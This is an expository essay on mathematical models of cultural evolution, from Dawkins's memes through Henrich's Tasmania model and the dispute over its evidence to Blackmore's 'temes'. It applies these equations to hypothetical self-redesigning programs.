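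Dawkins also gave no general measure of fitness. He proposed counting citations for a scientific idea, people whistling in the street for a tune, and sales for a style of shoe. These counts are not comparable, although on his account ideas, tunes and shoes all compete for the same human attention. He conceded that memes have no equivalent of alleles, the alternative versions of a gene that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. Models of selection usually track each variant's share of a population, and without a definite set of rivals it is unclear which other memes to include when calculating a meme's share.

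Dawkins was relaxed about all this, because his aim had been to show that genes were not the only possible basis for evolution. He wasn't sure that culture was suited to a Darwinian process at all. He had expected memes to get into computers, and thought the first unwanted one would arise from an error in copying a legitimate program, but programmers wrote the viruses of the 1980s. He ended the chapter by contrasting replicators, which are blind, with people, who can foresee consequences and so resist them. A program that tests a change before passing it on doesn't fit either category.

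### Learning from parents, peers and elders

The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza, whom Dawkins mentioned as exploring similar ideas, worked with the theoretical biologist Marcus Feldman. They avoided the problem of units by choosing traits that a person either has or lacks. In their 1976 paper, *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission*, everyone is born unskilled. Some people become skilled before adulthood, with a probability that depends on whether one or both of their parents have the skill.

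Their book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981) distinguishes three ways people learn cultural traits: from their parents (vertical transmission), from others of their own generation (horizontal) and from older people who are not their parents, such as teachers (oblique). For horizontal and oblique transmission, they drew on the theory of epidemics (Ram, Liberman and Feldman, 2019). Unlike human genes, a habit can pass between classmates, as measles does.

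*Model 6*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, works through a simple case of learning from parents. Let p be the share of adults with some habit, such as saying grace before meals, and suppose that people choose partners without regard to it.

| Mother | Father | Share of couples | Chance that a child takes up the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it | Has it | p² | 1 |
| Has it | Lacks it | p(1 − p) | ½ + s/2 |
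| Lacks it | Has it | p(1 − p) | ½ + s/2 |
| Lacks it | Lacks it | (1 − p)² | 0 |

The number s measures how attractive the habit is to a child who sees both options at home. If s is 0, the child is equally likely to follow either parent. If s is 1, one parent's example is always enough. Multiplying each couple's share by the child's chance and adding up the rows gives the habit's share in the next generation, p′:

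p′ = p² + (1 + s)p(1 − p) = p + sp(1 − p)

Suppose that 30% of adults say grace and s is 0.2. Both partners say it in 9% of couples, one partner does in 42%, and neither does in 49%. All the children take it up when both parents say it, and so do 60% of the children in mixed families, which adds 25.2 percentage points. In the next generation, 34.2% say grace.

All of that increase comes from mixed families, because children whose parents agree do what their parents do. Anything that makes mixed couples rarer therefore slows the change. If half of all couples match people with the same habit and the other half form at random, mixed couples fall to 21% and the new share is only 32.1%. If every couple matches, the share never changes, however attractive the habit is.

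Peers can be included as a further step. Each young person who lacks the habit looks at n people of the same age, and if at least one of them has it, takes it up with probability h:

p″ = p′ + (1 − p′)h[1 − (1 − p′)ⁿ]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the n companions has the habit. If 10% of people start with the habit and h is 0.1, the share rises to 10.9% when each person has one companion and to 13.7% when each has five. Extra companions help a rare habit most, since a single companion who has it can pass it on. The comparison with parents somewhat favours peers, because in this version peers can persuade someone to take up the habit but not to drop it.

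Parents and peers can also influence people in opposite directions. *Model 6* gives the example of smoking, which parents discourage and peers encourage. With moderate pressure on each side, the share of people who smoke settles at about 60%. With only one of these pressures, either everyone or no one would end up smoking.

Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and two colleagues compared some of these routes in a survey of Stanford students, published in 1982. The students resembled their mothers more in religious denomination and their fathers more in politics. Children seem to learn from their parents first and then revise what they learned as they meet peers and other adults. Learning from peers is probably a large part of why culture changes faster than genes, although it also lets a harmful habit spread before anyone notices the harm.

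### Guided variation and biased transmission

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson were more interested in how people change culture as they acquire it. People receive their genes passively, but they choose among ideas and alter the ones they adopt. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Boyd and Richerson classified the effects of this behaviour as separate forces, alongside natural selection, which also acts on culture. For example, Richerson and Boyd (2000) later pointed out in *Evolution* that others can no longer imitate a man who has died through drinking and driving.

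Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, stress that Boyd and Richerson had explained in 1985 why evolutionary models don't require memes to be discrete units. A cultural trait can be a quantity, such as the length of an arrow or the number of hours a baker leaves dough to rise.

Guided variation occurs when people copy someone without any preference and then improve what they copied by their own experience. Suppose that each new baker copies the rising time of an older baker picked at random, tries out a few changes, and moves a fraction a of the way towards the time that makes the best bread, T. Random copying leaves the average, m, where it was. The experiments then move it:

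m′ = m + a(T − m)

The average covers the same fraction of the remaining distance in every generation.

In biased transmission, people do no experiments but prefer some existing variants to others. Let p be the share of bakers who use a better recipe. Each of the others looks at one baker picked at random, who uses the better recipe with probability p, and then switches to it with probability s. *Model 3*, from the same tutorial as *Model 6*, gives the result:

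p′ = p + sp(1 − p)

This is the same equation as for parents, except that s is now the strength of the bakers' preference. The product p(1 − p) measures the variation in the population, which is largest when half the bakers use each recipe and zero when they all use the same one.

In each of two hypothetical villages, a tenth of the bakers leave their dough for 4 hours and the rest leave it for 2, so the average is 2.2 hours. The best time would be 10 hours, but nobody has tried it. Bakers in one village only choose between existing recipes, with s equal to 0.5. Bakers in the other copy a recipe at random and then adjust it, with a equal to 0.2.

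| Generation | Biased transmission: share using 4 hours | Biased transmission: average hours | Guided variation: average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 14.5% | 2.29 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 20.7% | 2.41 | 5.01 |
| 3 | 28.9% | 2.58 | 6.01 |
| 4 | 39.2% | 2.78 | 6.81 |
| 5 | 51.1% | 3.02 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 95.1% | 3.90 | 9.16 |
| 20 | 99.99% | 4.00 | 9.91 |

Biased transmission starts slowly, speeds up and then stops at 4 hours, because by then no variation is left. A stronger preference would have brought the village to 4 hours sooner, but not past it. Guided variation is fastest at the start and slows down only because the target is getting closer. It would have worked just as well if every baker had begun at 2 hours, and it can produce a variant that nobody had at the start, as *Model 2* shows for a case with two variants. In the Price equation, biased transmission contributes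 to the selection term and guided variation to the transmission term.

The second village does better partly because I built the answer into its equation by putting the 10 hours in T from the start. The model assumes that bakers can tell whether a slightly longer rise makes better bread, which they must be able to do to reach 10 hours.

The two forces also leave different traces in historical records. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, modelled farmers who each get one piece of evidence about a new seed per season and act on it only if it is clear enough. Suppose the evidence each season clearly favours the new seed for 20% of farmers, clearly but wrongly favours the old seed for 5%, and is unclear for the other 75%. Adoption then rises from zero to 20%, 35%, 46% and 55% in the first four seasons, and levels off at 80%. The rise is steepest at the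 beginning, whatever percentages are chosen. If farmers demand clearer evidence, they make fewer mistakes, so more of them end up with the better seed, but adoption takes longer.

Biased transmission instead produces an S-shaped curve, with a slow start. Henrich reports that S-curves dominate a literature of more than 3,000 studies, on subjects from hybrid corn in Iowa to bottle-feeding and new ways of teaching mathematics. Curves that are steepest at the start are rare, though one describes how isolated doctors adopted an antibiotic. He concludes that people mostly copy others selectively and that their own cost-benefit calculations matter less than most social scientists assume. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because other processes can also produce an S-curve. According to *Model 3*, these sometimes include changes that individuals make without copying anyone.

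People may copy a recipe for its own merits, because a prestigious baker uses it, or because most others do. Boyd and Richerson modelled these biases separately because they lead to different results. Conformity, for instance, can preserve differences between villages even when people move between them, because newcomers adopt the local custom.

### What the equations assume

The equations for guided variation and biased transmission rest on four assumptions that are mostly harmless for bakers:

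- The learner and the artefact are separate.
- The learning rule and its target come from outside the model and stay the same.
- There are generations to count.
- Variants from different times are comparable.

A self-redesigning artefact puts pressure on each of them.

#### Learner and artefact

The baker does the learning, so the baker's palate and patience determine a, the fraction of the distance that each generation covers. Changing the recipe doesn't change the baker's palate or patience, so m can change while a stays the same. When a program does its own learning, its design determines both a and m.

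Suppose we score a program as a percentage of some fixed target, and at each redesign it closes a fraction of the remaining gap equal to half its current score. At 10%, it closes 5% of the gap and reaches 14.5%. It then closes 7.25% of the remaining gap and reaches 20.7%, and the next three redesigns bring it to 28.9%, 39.2% and 51.1%. These percentages are the same as in the table for biased transmission because, when a equals su, guided variation has the same equation: u′ = u + su(1 − u), where u is the score as a fraction of the target.

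The program has no rivals, and nobody chooses between variants. Yet its progress follows the same S-curve that Henrich took as a sign of selective copying. An S-curve in the performance of self-redesigning artefacts is therefore not evidence of selection among them.

Biased transmission also changes if the artefacts do the choosing. A population might contain two versions of a program, each able to inspect the other and adopt its design. If each version judges designs by standards that favour its own, no program ever switches, so s is zero and the shares stay the same, even if one version is much better by any outside measure. Bakers are less likely to get stuck this way because they don't get their taste from the recipe they use.

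#### The learning rule and its target

People's learning rules are not quite fixed either. Richerson and Boyd write that the rules "have to come from somewhere", and they trace at least some of them to genes. Genes give us the sensations of pleasure and pain that make some foods more appealing than others, though even these sensations have surprising results, such as the popularity of painfully hot spices. But genes change so much more slowly than recipes that treating the rules as constant is a fair approximation. Boyd and Richerson's book also has a chapter on a runaway process in which preferences about whom to copy change along with the traits people copy.

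If an artefact can alter only its learning rule, it changes how fast it approaches its target but usually not the target itself. Each redesign multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − a, so raising a from 0.2 to 0.5 closes the gap sooner. If a is more than 1, the artefact overshoots, and if a is more than 2, every redesign takes it further from the target. An artefact that sets a to 0 stops changing, so it can't correct that mistake.

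Changing the target has larger effects. The program in the table below starts with a score of 2.2 and always closes 20% of the gap between its score and its target.

| How the program sets its target | Score after 10 redesigns | Score after 50 redesigns |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Its current score | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Its current score plus 5 | 12.2 | 52.2 |
| Twice its current score | 13.6 | about 20,000 |

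One equation thus gives a plateau, no change, steady growth or explosive growth. These figures are not forecasts, because they assume that the program can close a fifth of any gap it sets itself, and people disagree about whether a real program can do that.

Learning towards a fixed target also corrects copying errors. If a baker copies a rising time wrong by an hour, learning reduces the error to 48 minutes in the next generation and to less than 7 minutes after ten. But if the error is in the target itself, the same learning leads later bakers to a time that is an hour wrong. Small random errors in the target also accumulate. If they are typically one unit per generation, the target will be about ten units from where it started after a hundred generations. When people hold the target, they can check the artefact against it, but an artefact that carries its own target needs some other protection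 against these errors.

If the artefact can change both the rule and the target, the equation for guided variation still holds but no longer predicts anything, because a and T can take new values at every step. A forecast needs further equations for how a and T change. Several researchers have since tried to write such equations, including Lo and Zhao with their learning rule.

The closest human parallel to an artefact that redesigns itself is a society that deliberately changes how it makes decisions. Richerson and Boyd conceded in 2000 that their 1985 list of forces had left out collective choices like these, such as the Japanese government's decision after 1868 to imitate the West. They also thought that natural selection still acts when judgement fails. For example, firms do research and reorganise themselves to avoid bankruptcy, and bankruptcy removes those that get it wrong. Selection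 could also remove artefacts that choose bad targets, provided that several lineages compete and something outside them determines which ones continue.

#### Generations

Each equation advances one generation at a time. In Henrich's model, a step can be either a season or a human generation, and this works as long as everyone takes steps at about the same rate. But a program might rewrite itself a hundred times in an afternoon without leaving a copy, or run unchanged for a year and then train a successor. Suppose two programs each close 20% of the gap at every redesign, but one makes ten redesigns a day and the other makes one. Their progress per redesign is identical, but after a day the faster program has about 11% of its gap left and the slower one has 80%.

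We could instead measure progress per hour or per unit of computing. This works well until a redesign changes how long the next one takes, because generation length then evolves too.

Parents, peers and elders also become harder to tell apart. A program can take code from its immediate predecessor, from another program running at the same time, or from an ancestor archived a thousand versions ago. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's equations can still represent each source as a separate route with its own probability, but a program that can edit its own learning procedure can also change how much it relies on each source.

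#### Comparing variants over time

Calculating p requires recognising the same variant in successive generations, and calculating m requires a scale that keeps its meaning. Hours of rising time are such a scale because bread had to rise in 1785 and still had to in 1985. Programs may not have a feature that lasts in this way. If the trait is the number of times a program retries a failed task, it stops making sense when a new version replaces retries with another procedure. Dawkins's trouble with the symphony is worse for programs because their parts keep changing.

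The usual solution is to ignore the design and measure performance on a fixed set of tasks. This scores every version on one scale, but the scale becomes useless once new versions solve all the tasks, and it may miss whatever the redesign was meant to improve. However, old software, unlike the bakers of 1785, can be copied exactly and retested beside new versions, on tasks nobody had thought of when it was written.

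## Whether culture is copied or reconstructed, 1996 to 2014

In the equations for biased transmission, a baker who decides to switch recipes ends up with the other baker's recipe. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber doubted this, arguing in *Explaining Culture* (1996) that people seldom copy ideas from one another. They see or hear part of what someone else knows and rebuild the rest from their own knowledge and habits of mind. A pupil's idea may then resemble the teacher's mainly because the two think alike.

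### Sperber's objection to memes

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber point out in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014) that a child learning the word "dog" can imitate its sound but cannot observe its meaning. She has to reconstruct the meaning herself. If she hears the word while looking at a terrier, she has to work out that it also covers poodles but not cats.

Suppose ten people stand in line and the first draws a five-pointed star with one arm too long. Each of the others looks at the previous drawing for a few seconds and then draws it from memory. Ten photocopiers would reproduce the long arm, but people who recognise a star will probably just draw a star, so the long arm will soon disappear. If the first person draws a meaningless scribble instead, the others have no familiar shape to rely on and must copy it as best they can, and the tenth scribble may look nothing like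 the first. The star survives better than the scribble even though people relied less on copying to draw it.

In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber made the general point that very similar versions of a cultural item can follow one another in a causal chain without memetic inheritance. The star drawings are such a chain. Each one prompted the next, but they look alike largely because of what people already knew about stars. A stable tradition is therefore not evidence that people copy accurately.

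Sperber called the forms on which people's reconstructions converge "attractors", and the tendency to converge on them is called cultural attraction. It stops errors from accumulating, as learning towards a fixed target does. Suppose each person's hand adds a random error of about 1 millimetre to the length of the star's arm, but each person also corrects half of the difference between the arm they saw and that of a regular star. The typical error then stays just above 1 millimetre, however long the chain is. This works without accurate copying, provided that everyone has the same star in mind.

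Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, observe that people remember a story without its irrelevant details and a foreign word with the sounds of their own language. In their imagined example, the recipe for a popular foreign stew changes similarly. Cooks alter the proportions, mostly without noticing, and their changes tend towards the local cuisine, until a new recipe replaces the original in what people remember and eat.

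Boyd and Richerson had allowed for learners changing what they learn, which they called guided variation. Sperber and Claidière object that Boyd and Richerson treated it as one force among several and assumed that learning otherwise preserves what people learn. In Sperber and Claidière's view, people nearly always change what they learn to make it easier, and exact recall, as of a telephone number, is a limiting case. Their examples don't measure how strongly attraction affects a particular tradition. One test would be to plant an error and see whether it survives. A student taking notes from a lecturer who spells badly will usually correct the mistakes, whereas a copyist would repeat them.

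### Henrich and Boyd's reply

In 2002, Henrich and Boyd answered Sperber and two anthropologists who had made similar criticisms, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer. They accepted for the sake of argument that ideas shade into one another, that people copy badly, and that minds pull ideas towards attractors. They used three models to argue that none of this prevents selection from shaping culture.

#### Strong attractors

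One of their examples is sharecropping in Illinois, where Young and Burke had found that nearly all contracts either split the crop equally or give the landowner two shares for each of the farmer's, even though land quality varies widely within a community. Whole-number ratios are easy to remember, so someone who encounters a split of 1.4 to 1 may think of it as one of the two standard contracts.

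In the simulation, 200 people held ideas of a fair split that spanned the range between the two standard contracts. Each learner picked someone to learn from and adopted that person's idea, shifted halfway towards one of the contracts. Learners slightly preferred people whose ideas were closer to a two-to-one split, which changed anyone's chance of being picked by at most 5%.

Halving the distance to an attractor each round removes 97% of it in five rounds. By then nearly everyone holds one of the two standard ideas, so the attractors have little further effect and the weak preference determines what happens next. It raises the odds that a person holds the two-to-one contract by about 5% a round, which takes that contract from 40% of people to 90% in just over 50 rounds. Strong attraction has turned a continuous range of ideas into two distinct variants, and the ordinary equation for selection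 between discrete variants describes how their shares change from then on.

This result depends on having at least two attractors. If there were only one, everyone would converge on it, leaving no variation for selection to act on. Selection also can't establish a form that lies between attractors. Even if a split of 1.5 to 1 made the most money, farmers in this model would not settle on it. Selection therefore determines only which form spreads among those that Sperber's attractors allow to last.

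#### Poor copying and conformity

Another of the models has two beliefs, A and B, and learners who misread other people's beliefs 20% of the time. If each learner copies one person, a population that begins with everyone holding A soon splits evenly between A and B. Henrich and Boyd then let each learner observe ten people and adopt whichever belief seems more common. The table assumes that learners settle ties by tossing a coin.

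| Generation | Share holding A if learners copy one person | Share holding A if learners follow the majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 68% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 54% | 97.3% |
| 10 | 50% | 97.3% |

When everyone holds A, a learner who follows the majority adopts the wrong belief only if they misread about half of the ten people, which happens about 2% of the time. So the population passes on its beliefs accurately even though its members often misread one another.

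Conformity also hinders good new ideas while they are still rare. Henrich and Boyd found that a better belief can spread anyway if people prefer to learn from successful people and the belief makes its holders much more successful, for example twice as successful. They conceded that selection on culture, unlike selection on genes, has to be fairly strong to overcome copying errors.

#### What the reply saves and what it gives up

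The remaining model requires neither discrete variants nor exact copying, and Henrich later used it to explain how a population can lose a skill. Together, the three models show that Boyd and Richerson's population approach can describe traditions and adaptation even if Sperber is right about how individuals learn.

They do not support Dawkins's account of memes, because he thought memes had to be copied accurately to succeed. The equation for replicators works well in the sharecropping model. But the two contracts persist because people round other ratios to them, so no one has to copy a contract accurately. Calling such a contract a replicator is a convenient approximation.

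### Selection as a special case of attraction

Claidière and colleagues wanted a more general model, with selection as one case of it. They distinguish four ways to describe culture, each narrower than the last:

- A population contains items of different types, and the numbers of each type change.
- The population evolves if its earlier composition largely explains its later composition.
- It undergoes selection if it also meets Lewontin's conditions.
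- It consists of replicators if inheritance works by copying.

Memetics applies only if all four descriptions are true of culture, and Boyd and Richerson's models apply only if the first three are. Claidière and colleagues argue that culture in general fits only the first two, although some parts of it also fit the others.

Their formal tool is a table that records how many later items of every type each present item brings about. One example concerns the word "data" when English speakers first borrowed it from Latin. Some people said "dar-ta", which was closer to the Latin, and some said "day-ta", which fits the sounds of English better. The numbers are invented:

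| | Later uses of "dar-ta" | Later uses of "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each use of "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| Each use of "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

People who hear either pronunciation repeat it equally often, so if nothing else happened, the shares would never change. But people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta" themselves, and the reverse is rare. If "day-ta" begins as one use in a thousand, its share reaches 44% after a single step and eventually settles at 86%. That is a ratio of about 6.3 to 1, the square root of 4/0.1, where 4 and 0.1 are the rates of switching to and from "day-ta".

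If every number off the diagonal were zero, each type would produce only its own kind, and the table would reduce to the standard model of selection. In this sense, selection is a special case of attraction. Very small numbers off the diagonal would act as mutation rates.

A folktale is at the opposite extreme. A memory of the tale leads to tellings, and tellings lead to memories, but neither directly produces its own kind, just as Butler's butterfly laid an egg, not a butterfly. Suppose that each person who remembers the tale tells it to six listeners, and that a listener has to hear it five times to remember it. Each memory then leads to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 new memories, so the tale spreads. Claidière and colleagues admit that one could treat the step from one memory to the next as a single generation and use an ordinary model of selection, but this would ignore how listeners assemble their own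 version from several tellings.

The "data" example may not require anything beyond the Price equation. If every later use counts as a descendant of the use that caused it, each "dar-ta" leaves 9 descendants and each "day-ta" only 5.1, so the selection term favours "dar-ta". The transmission term favours "day-ta" and is larger at first, but the two terms cancel when "day-ta" reaches 86%. Selection and transmission were opposed in the same way among Nettle's singers, who preferred complicated songs but sang them more simply. The table does, however, show which forms turn into which, a detail lost in the Price equation's average.

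The paper describes the table as a rudimentary sketch of a model. It uses "attractor" for any type whose share tends to rise, and acknowledges that the word describes a trend without explaining it. The explanation for "day-ta" has to come from facts about English speakers.

### How a population can lose a skill

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. Some tools had apparently gone out of use. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the Tasmanian record about 3,500 years ago.

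Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, blamed isolation, which left Tasmanians with fewer people to learn from. In his model, z measures a person's skill at something like making nets. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. The most likely result for a learner is α below the expert's level, so α is large for a skill that is hard to pick up. The number β measures how much results vary between learners. A few of them surpass the expert, through luck or experiment. The change in average skill per generation is:

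Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Henrich draws the learners' results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extreme values. Its average is 0.577β above its most likely value, and the best of N results is on average another β ln N higher. If the expert's skill is h, the best learner reaches h − α + β(0.577 + ln N) on average, and the next generation copies this learner. Average skill stays about the same distance below the best skill in each generation, so the two change by about the same amount.

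A population keeps its skill if the number of learners, N, is at least e raised to the power α/β − 0.577. When α is 7 and β is 1, it needs about 616 learners. For a harder skill, with α at 8 and β still 1, it needs about 1,674.

| Learners | Change per generation, α = 7 | Change per generation, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
| 800 | +0.26 | −0.74 |
| 616 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 200 | −1.12 | −2.12 |

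Henrich estimated that about 800 Tasmanians were learning a given craft. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 800, people would keep improving at the easier skill in the table but get worse at the harder one. He thought this matched the archaeological record, in which Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared.

Variation among learners helps a population in this model because without it nobody would surpass the expert. If β falls from 1 to 0.5 while α stays at 7, the population needs about 675,000 learners instead of 616. The equation can also represent Sperber's attraction. When learners all simplify a net in the same way, α is large and β is small, so adding learners helps little. Henrich and Boyd suggested that some religious beliefs are like this, and didn't expect such beliefs to improve cumulatively.

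If copying involves no systematic loss, α is zero and the formula gives a threshold of 0.56 of a learner, so one learner is enough. But Henrich notes that perfect copying also makes β zero. Average skill then neither falls nor rises, so a community would keep its nets but never improve them.

### The dispute over the evidence

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model's assumptions and the use of Tasmania to support it. They say bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians were still making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes when Europeans arrived. If a population loses its hardest skills first when it has fewer learners, Tasmanians should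 have stopped making canoes before they stopped making bone points.

Vaesen and colleagues also looked for studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation for complex technology, such as the risks of the local environment. Six of the eight they found showed no effect of population size. They doubted that people copy the best person available. Several studies of small societies suggest that people learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where learners copied only a parent or only the majority, population size made no difference to skill.

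Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later the same year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. The 2004 model had already included learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change per generation is p times as large, and the threshold is the same. The effect of population size disappears only when p is zero. Henrich and colleagues cited research on foragers who learn first from their parents and later from more skilled people, and laboratory experiments in which group size affected how much skill a group accumulated.

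Henrich and colleagues also argued that a census is the wrong measure of N, which is the number of people who share information with one another and may include members of many different groups. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, since archaeologists can't count such contacts directly. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so their reply doesn't answer the objection about bone points.

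Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, had already questioned the assumption that every learner can observe the whole population. When he divided the population into groups and gave learners realistically small networks, population size had little effect on average skill under a wide range of conditions. Network size and the rate of copying errors usually mattered more. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for Henrich's model, and comparisons between societies give mixed results. The equation still holds for learners who behave as it assumes, and the experiments suggest that people sometimes do.

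### Copied files and rewritten programs

Computers copy files exactly, so an error planted in a program will be in every copy. The exact recall that Sperber and Claidière treated as a limiting case is routine for computers. Sperber's objection about fidelity therefore doesn't apply to copied files, though it may still apply to what people do with them. If a thousand cooks download the same recipe, their stews will still drift towards the local cuisine.

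The objection also applies when a program reads the design it received and writes a new one. The program may replace an unusual procedure with a more familiar one, as the cooks did with the foreign stew. Successive versions could then resemble one another because the same kind of system keeps rewriting them in the same way, so the resemblance would not show that they had inherited much. Planting a harmless oddity in the first version and looking for it in later ones would help distinguish inheritance from reconstruction. Researchers have since run chains of this kind with language models.

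Copied files don't need Henrich and Boyd's correction by majority, and it may not work for rewritten files. The correction relies on a learner's misreadings of ten people being independent. A program that misinterprets one design is likely to make the same error with nine similar ones, so taking a majority would correct very little.

Claidière and colleagues use a table that shows which types produce which. Copied files produce only their own type, which is ordinary selection. Rewriting turns some types into others, and the table can represent this if all the types are known beforehand. A new design needs a new row and column, which nobody can fill in until the design exists.

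Exact copying also changes Henrich's model, even if the rewriting is as error-prone as human learning. In the original model, the expert dies and the next generation can learn only from the best of the learners. If exact copies of all earlier versions remain available, every attempt can start from the best version so far. With α at 7 and β at 1, a single attempt has about one chance in 1,100 of improving on it. If someone can still tell which version is best, two hundred learners would improve on it about once every six generations and lose nothing in between, whereas in the original model they would lose 1.12 points of skill per generation.

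## Whether technology that copies itself must evolve, 2004 to 2010

Dawkins thought that memes needed accurate copying to succeed, and computers copy far more accurately than people do. The psychologist Susan Blackmore concluded that computers were becoming the copying machinery for a new replicator. On *Tremes*, a page on her website, she dates the proposal to a TED lecture she gave in 2008. She first called the new replicator a "teme", short for technological meme, and later a "treme".

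### Blackmore's third replicator

The fullest version of the argument from this period is an essay of 2010 by Blackmore, in *Temes*. Its steps are:

1. If information is copied with variation, and only some of the copies are copied again, natural selection follows and produces new designs.
2. Genes were the first replicator on Earth. They built plants and animals, which carry genes but are not themselves copied.
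3. One of those animals, a social ape, began to imitate. Human brains thus became copying machinery for a second replicator, the meme.
4. People then built computers, which store and copy information with very high fidelity. Computers have also begun to vary information and to select it.
5. Computers are therefore becoming copying machinery for a third replicator, as brains did for the second.

A reader, Hans-Cees Speel, asked why temes weren't simply more memes. Blackmore replied that she had considered the question repeatedly for years and had settled on the rule that a new replicator needs new machinery for all three processes: copying, variation and selection. She offered two definitions of a teme, neither of which counts people as machines. The broader one covers any information that machines copy, vary and select, and the narrower one covers only digital information treated this way.

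By this rule, most of the content on the internet in 2010 was not temes, because people wrote the songs and jokes and passed them on. Blackmore guessed that machines alone copied, varied and selected a tiny but growing amount of information, and she asked whether any expert could measure it.

The roboticist Alan Winfield suggested a small test case: robots in his Bristol laboratory that imitated one another's movements. They could observe one another only through their own sensors, so they copied imperfectly, and each robot chose which observed movements to perform. Blackmore thought these robots might be among the first teme machines under her broader definition, but not under her narrower one, because they copied actions and sounds rather than digital files.

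Blackmore's favourite example, the search engine, is a weaker case than the robots. A search engine selects, and each page of results is a new combination. But the engine assembles every results page from its index, so later pages are not copied from a good one. The websites it lists are copied, and a high ranking helps them get copied, but people wrote most of them. Her other candidates included spam websites that programs generate automatically. A program that generated such sites, tracked their rankings and produced more of whatever ranked well would fit her definition much better. So would a self-redesigning artefact that tested several versions of itself and kept one.

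She expected temes to spread over the planet as people had, only faster, and to use ever more energy. She thought people might end up as little more than suppliers of power, like mitochondria, which were once free-living cells and now provide energy inside larger ones. She also argued that people could not control such a vast evolutionary process from inside it.

The five steps are not enough to support these predictions. They show at most that machines can carry out every part of natural selection, not how much that process would produce or how quickly. People can also be part of an evolutionary process and still control much of it, as dog breeders do.

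### Wilkins on starting from replicators

An earlier version of the argument had appeared in *New Scientist* in August 2009, and the philosopher John Wilkins answered it in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009). Wilkins, a former enthusiast for memes, had come to think that culture evolves but contains very few replicators. Dawkins had abstracted the idea of a replicator from genes, which have a digital code, and Wilkins saw no reason why evolution in general should work that way. Dawkins's example was people copying the habit of wearing a baseball cap backwards. Wilkins asked how many degrees "backwards" is, since the habit spreads but has no code that a copier could get exactly right.

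Wilkins also argued that replicators do nothing alone. He had once watched someone isolate DNA, and the smoky white goo just sat in the test tube, slowly breaking down. DNA needs a cell to be copied, the cell needs an environment, and an organism uses different parts of its DNA at different stages of life.

Wilkins preferred to start from the philosopher James Griesemer's idea of a reproducer, a material thing that develops and produces offspring. Griesemer requires some of the parent's material to pass into the offspring, but Wilkins required only that the parent help to cause the offspring and that the two resemble each other more than unrelated individuals do. On this view, evolving machines would be one more population of things that develop and reproduce. They would be new, but every species is new when it appears, so being third would not make them special.

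The complaint about codes has little force against temes, since computer files are digital, but the complaint about machinery applies fully. A program on a disk is as inert as the DNA in the tube, and what happens to it depends on the computer that runs it and the people who pay to keep that computer running.

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) is a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name. In his review, the philosopher Kim Sterelny defended replicators on narrower ground. He accepted that evolution can happen without them, but argued that complicated adaptations require high fidelity, because they accumulate from small improvements and each has to survive long enough for the next to build on it. He knew of no feasible source of such fidelity that didn't depend on replication somewhere. Human culture depends on it indirectly,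 because people can pass on skills accurately only with brains that evolved through the replication of genes. A program that designs its successor might also depend on replication indirectly. It needn't copy itself, but it relies on computers to make exact copies of any files it keeps.

### Yudkowsky on companies and nanodevices

In a 2007 essay on Read the Sequences that compares companies with stars, Yudkowsky replied to Perry Metzger. Metzger had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely, because limited resources and competitors that pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure. Yudkowsky asked how much selection pressure they would produce. He argued that complex adaptations need seven conditions, and that companies and well-designed nanodevices each fail to meet several of them.

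| Condition | Companies | Nanodevices with encrypted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| They replicate | Occasionally, through spin-offs | Yes |
| They differ substantially in their characteristics | Yes | No |
| They differ substantially in how much they reproduce | To some extent | Hardly at all |
| Characteristics stay correlated with reproduction | Weakly | There is almost nothing to correlate |
| Offspring inherit characteristics faithfully over many generations | No | Yes |
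| New individuals often make up a large part of the population | No | Only until materials run out |
| All this continues for many rounds | Ten generations at most so far | No |

#### Companies

Bankruptcy removes badly run companies, so the survivors tend to be competent, but Yudkowsky argues that this sorting supplies very little of a company's design. If half of all companies fail in each round, one round supplies one bit of information and ten rounds supply ten bits, enough to pick out one design from 1,024. A feature that takes a hundred bits to specify is one possibility among about 10³⁰, so ten rounds of bankruptcy could not have selected it, and somebody must have thought of it. Selection supplies thousands of bits over time in biology, where mutations are random, but in business bankruptcy adds only a handful to the thousands that people supply.

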